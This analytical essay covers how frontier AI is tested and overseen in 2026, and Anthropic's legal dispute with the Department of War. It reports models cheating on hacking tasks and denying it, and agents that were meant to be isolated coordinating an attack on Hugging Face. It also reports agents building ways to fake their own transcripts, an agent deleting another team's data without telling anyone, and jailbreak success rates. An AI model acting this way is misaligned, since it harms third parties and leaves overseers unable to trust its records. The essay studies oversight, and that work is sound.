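The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers, sometimes before release. Its testers can get versions without the usual safeguards, which reveal more of what a model can do. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A tester that depends on companies for access can therefore still publish results they dislike.

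Confidential testing carries its own risks. In August the institute disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July also happened during testing, in an outside partner's system that was connected to the internet by mistake. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company now asks such partners to tell the model exactly what is off limits, monitor it continuously, and normally test without internet access. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the company being tested sets some of the testers' rules.

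The US government discloses less. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to publish it. Outsiders who hear that a model has passed therefore don't know what the evaluation required.

A company can also invite outside investigators in. During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The public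 could not have learned this by testing the released product.

Wijk and colleagues were unusually clear about their terms. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. When they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set.

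OpenAI still chose what the investigators examined. The agreed period began on 26 June, and OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that an internal team had noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May and had not passed the warning up. This important failure fell outside the agreed period. OpenAI's own report supplied some of the missing information, but a less candid company could have left the warning out.

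The agents may make such investigations harder. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had built working methods of faking some of the recorded actions. An investigator who relies on transcripts therefore has to ask whether the model could have altered them.

### Tests of released models

Outsiders don't need a company's permission to test a model that anyone can buy. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

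Gray Swan's test of cheating covers 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

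These results are valuable because the same people tested every model in the same way, which companies' own reports rarely allow. The best models in the test were closed and some of the worst were open, which suggests that openness alone doesn't ensure good behaviour. It lets people find faults but doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix them.

A low rate can also mislead. On requests for help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan estimates that one attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeds 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

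$$1-(1-q)^k,$$

where $q$ is the rate for a single attempt. It reaches about half after 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and after 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. The difference matters if the company notices and bans a persistent attacker, but much less if it doesn't.

Gray Swan cannot test what a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2 or the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its tests show how a model behaves, not how the developer trained it. A company can also change a model on its own servers after the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had silently placed a restriction on Claude Fable 5 and changed course in June 2026 after a backlash. The tests are meant to reduce how much readers must take on trust, but the questions are private, so readers still have to trust Gray Swan to have written fair ones.

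### The review of the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. It gave the material to a committee of five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the committee's job was to verify the proof, explain it, check which earlier work it used and decide how to release it.

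OpenAI had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But a proof can pass this check and still prove the wrong statement. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work its construction relies on.

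The committee did not need to know how OpenAI had trained its model. A proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, so experts can check it even if the method of discovery is secret. Withholding methods is therefore easier to justify in mathematics than when a company says its model will not deceive customers, because the company has no comparable proof of that claim.

Credit was harder to settle, even in this case. The committee could compare the argument with earlier papers, but outsiders who can't see the training data can't easily tell whether the model learned the steps from those papers or worked them out independently.

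The committee at first withheld OpenAI's material. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues planned to release the Lean proof only after validating it. Other scientists objected to the delay. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay because their review had caught real problems, but accepted that a group should not set such a policy for itself. That day they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed.

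Publishing work does not guarantee that anyone will check it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Many of the papers with Lean code had not yet gone through the further tests that AI-written code needs. With hundreds of papers and few experts to check them, a published error can go unnoticed for a long time.

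### Whether cleared inspectors would be enough

Supporters of government security rules can reply that inspectors with security clearances could check work that is kept secret from the public. The inspectors could read the training methods, examine unreleased models and search a log of every program run, so they might see more than Slotnick's rule would have revealed.

If inspectors checked the unpublished work, the public would have to trust the inspectors. In 1970 a cleared official could have told the students at Illinois that nobody was designing warheads on the machine, but could not have shown them the evidence. The official would probably have worked for the same government that was fighting the Vietnam War. An inspector of frontier AI might likewise work for a government that wants to use the models, or depend on the company to be invited back.

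Both sides have a point, and the evidence so far doesn't settle the question. The UK institute and the METR investigators published unwelcome findings, so confidential access does not always keep inspectors quiet. But these are the cases that became public, and outsiders cannot count the unwelcome findings that inspectors agreed to withhold.

A trial could give better evidence of whether inspection can replace publication. Inspectors could write sealed reports on a set of records, and the company or government could publish both once the danger had passed, perhaps after two years. If outside readers then often found serious faults that the inspectors had missed or played down, inspection would be a poor substitute for publication. The Yang–Mills material already allows a small trial of this kind, because mathematicians can now look for errors in the proof that the committee accepted.

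For records that must stay secret permanently, two teams could search them separately. If the first finds $a$ faults, the second finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}.$$

If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so they have probably missed about four. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same subtle faults, and planting some faults deliberately would help to measure this. Neither method would detect inspectors who find a fault and agree to hide it. To judge that risk, the public would need to know what happened to inspectors who had reported bad news, and whether the company or the government let them inspect again.

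## Whether a researcher or a company can refuse the government's terms

A government can impose serious consequences on a company that refuses its terms. In 1970 Slotnick opposed classified work on the ILLIAC IV. He lost the machine but kept his ARPA funding. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for two purposes. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation means that the department considers a supplier a security risk, and it restricts the use of that supplier in government work.

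### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and memos the government had to produce. The Department of War gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

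In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because it thought the model could not yet do this reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. That is a technical judgement, and a better model might change it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A promise to use Claude lawfully could not answer this objection, because Anthropic objected that the law allowed too much.

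Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model the military had already installed. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, nevertheless accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The accusation had some basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, recalled that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. The department was right to object to that arrangement, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But it could have negotiated the exceptions in advance or bought from someone else.

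On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept it. If the company refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and an essential supplier.

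Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He acknowledged that the government could choose another company, writing that "it is the Department's prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, as worded, covered work unconnected with defence. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

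### What the courts decided

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the department had made two designations under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. One designation rested on a 2010 law about national security systems, and Anthropic challenged it in California. The other rested on a 2018 law about the government's supply chain, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations made under it.

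In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's own memo supported the first finding, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

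The government's technical case also narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic explained that it could not reach an installed model, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each version before using it, and that many other suppliers could tamper with their products too. Testing can miss tampering, because a model may misbehave only in rare situations that testers don't try. But if the department can't detect tampering, it has the same reason to worry about models from Google or OpenAI.

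Lin did not require the department to buy from Anthropic. The department could choose any supplier, but it could not blacklist a company for its opinions.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

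On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes both opinions. CCIA is a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Under the 2018 law, a supplier is a risk if it might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words require bad intent. Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed, holding that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". They reasoned that to manipulate something can simply mean to control it skilfully, and that to deny can mean to decline to grant.

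Henderson thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the department considers unreasonable.

Henderson's reading suits this case better than the majority's, although the majority has a point that a system that fails in the field does the same harm whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the California evidence shows that it had little ability to enforce them. It could sue for breach of contract or refuse to supply the next model, but any supplier can do either.

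Both courts may be right about the laws they considered, since the 2010 law requires "an adversary" and the 2018 law is worded more broadly. But they disagree on the Constitution, where Lin found two violations and the appeals majority found none.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

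The Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September, without waiting for the outcome of the case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In court, however, the government gave the designation under the 2010 law a much narrower meaning than Hegseth's announcement had suggested. Its lawyers said that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing the department's software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth had not withdrawn the announcement when Lin ruled.

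### Secret work and forbidden uses

Anthropic accepted classified work, which Slotnick had opposed whatever its purpose. It obtained the clearance for that work and asked only for limits on what the military did with Claude.

Slotnick's rule required open publication, whereas Anthropic restricted particular uses. Anthropic allowed secret analysis of foreign intelligence, which Slotnick's rule would have barred. It would not have let the military use Claude to control a weapon that chooses its own targets in battle, though a published study of how such a weapon might choose them would have satisfied Slotnick's rule. The Illinois protesters who called themselves The People were closer to Anthropic's position, since by May 1970 they wanted only to rule out particular military purposes.

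A limit on uses addresses the feared harm more directly than a ban on secrecy does, but it is harder to check. People at Illinois could at least have checked whether work done on the machine was being published. Because Anthropic accepted secrecy, its limits applied inside classified systems, where neither the company nor the public could see whether the military respected them. Slotnick's stand is a closer precedent for an AI company that turns down all classified contracts than for Anthropic.

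### Google's staff and Project Maven

At Google the refusal came from the employees. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen employees resigned.

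In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The staff did not get everything they wanted, since Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Maven continued with other contractors, and Palantir became the most important of them.

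Google dropped its list of forbidden uses in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it in response to the protest. In its current principles, the company promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it decides case by case what that permits. By February 2026 Google was among the companies supplying the Pentagon's new internal network, according to Fortune.

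Some Google employees still object to the government's demands. In March 2026 a group of Google and OpenAI employees, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The brief may help Anthropic, but it does not change Google's or OpenAI's contracts.

### How the campus differed from the company

ARPA controlled the ILLIAC IV, so Slotnick could refuse only to have certain work done at Illinois, and the agency sent the machine to NASA. Anthropic owns Claude, and nobody can legally take the weights to a more willing operator unless the company agrees or the government compels it. The company therefore has something to withhold, which makes the case for refusal stronger than it was in 1970. This advantage applies mainly to future models, because the department could keep running an installed copy of Claude and Anthropic had no means of stopping it.

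ARPA paid for the whole of the ILLIAC IV, and a sponsor that pays for a machine has a good claim to decide what it is for. The Pentagon was only one of many customers for Claude, and its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so it had a weaker claim to dictate terms. If Slotnick could reasonably refuse ARPA, a company can more easily justify refusing a customer.

Anthropic's motives for refusing are harder to judge than Slotnick's, because he had no product to protect. Anthropic sells Claude partly on its reputation for caution, which the refusal may have helped, and a military accident involving Claude could have hurt sales. This weakens any comparison with an academic's stand on principle. But a company that has trained and tested a model knows a good deal about how it fails, and a manufacturer who warns that a product is unfit for some purpose is giving ordinary advice. Slotnick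 had no such technical reason for opposing classified work.

Most of the protesters at Illinois were students. They could worry ARPA, but the project did not need them. AI companies need their researchers, who are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor, so employees who act together should have more power than the students had. Google's retreat from Maven supports this, though its later return to military work suggests that employees have to keep up the pressure. A researcher who objects alone has less power than Slotnick, who directed the project, and may have no option but to resign.

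In both cases the work went elsewhere, but it went much faster in 2026. ARPA had one machine and had to wait until November 1975 for it to run reliably. The Pentagon could switch to models that already existed, and it moved most of its classified work within about seven months of the break. It had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. If each of these four companies had an even chance of refusing its terms, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept is

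$$1-0.5^4\approx 0.94.$$

The real figure is probably higher, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies. This weakens the precedent for anyone who hopes to prevent the work rather than just stay out of it.

A company with a much better model has more bargaining power. In April 2026, the government was discussing uses of Mythos Preview with Anthropic while still defending the designations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

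The two cases differ most in how the government responded. ARPA took the machine away from Slotnick but kept funding his group. In 2026 the government threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation, told every agency to drop the company, and tried to make military contractors drop it too. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most the Pentagon agreement could have brought in annually.

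The government also has other powers. In June, Constantin reports, a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on. The same month, the US ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. That order may have had nothing to do with the contract dispute, but it shows how easily a government can interrupt an AI company's business. ARPA's mild response in 1970 is therefore poor evidence that a company can refuse today without serious consequences.

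A company can go to court, which Slotnick never had to do, but the two rulings leave it unclear how much that would protect it. A European company would not necessarily be safer, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A company there that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Who should set the conditions

The main reason for letting elected governments set the terms is that voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, but can't remove the head of an AI company. Only a few companies make frontier models, and if all of them kept the same limit, they would in effect be making military policy that no legislature had passed.

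Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects on practical grounds to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on, because commanders would then be uncertain what they could rely on.

A supplier that states its conditions before signing controls only its own product, and the government can buy another. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits since it began using Claude, and Anthropic says it had received only praise for the model's performance. The demand for "any lawful use" came from Hegseth's memo, not from Congress. Congress could openly debate and pass a law giving the government the power to make AI companies supply models without conditions. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production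 Act, which Congress had passed, but instead chose a designation that the government could impose without first hearing from the company.

Accountability to voters also works badly for secret programmes, because voters cannot punish a government for something they don't know about. An American whom the military watched with Claude's help would probably never find out. A limit in the supplier's contract gives that person a little protection, but only if the military keeps to it.

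Suppliers can argue that they understand their product's faults and should not have to take part in something they think is wrong. But their freedom to decline is worth little if the government can ruin them for declining. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic's petition warns that the appeals ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

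The best reply is that once soldiers depend on a model, a supplier that changes its terms or withdraws has real power over them, whatever its reasons. Anthropic did not abuse that power. It kept limits already in the contract and offered to help the department switch suppliers, but a different company might be less careful. The government could guard against this with a notice period, or a rule like the one in the June memo, without calling an open disagreement a security risk.

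It is therefore fairest for the government to decide what it does, for suppliers to decide what they sell, and for both to state their terms before the government depends on the product. Slotnick meets this standard less well than Anthropic. ARPA had already spent heavily on the ILLIAC IV by January 1970, and there is no good evidence that he had told the agency before then that he would oppose classified work. But ARPA could still respond without much disruption, because the machine had not been delivered and nobody yet depended on it.
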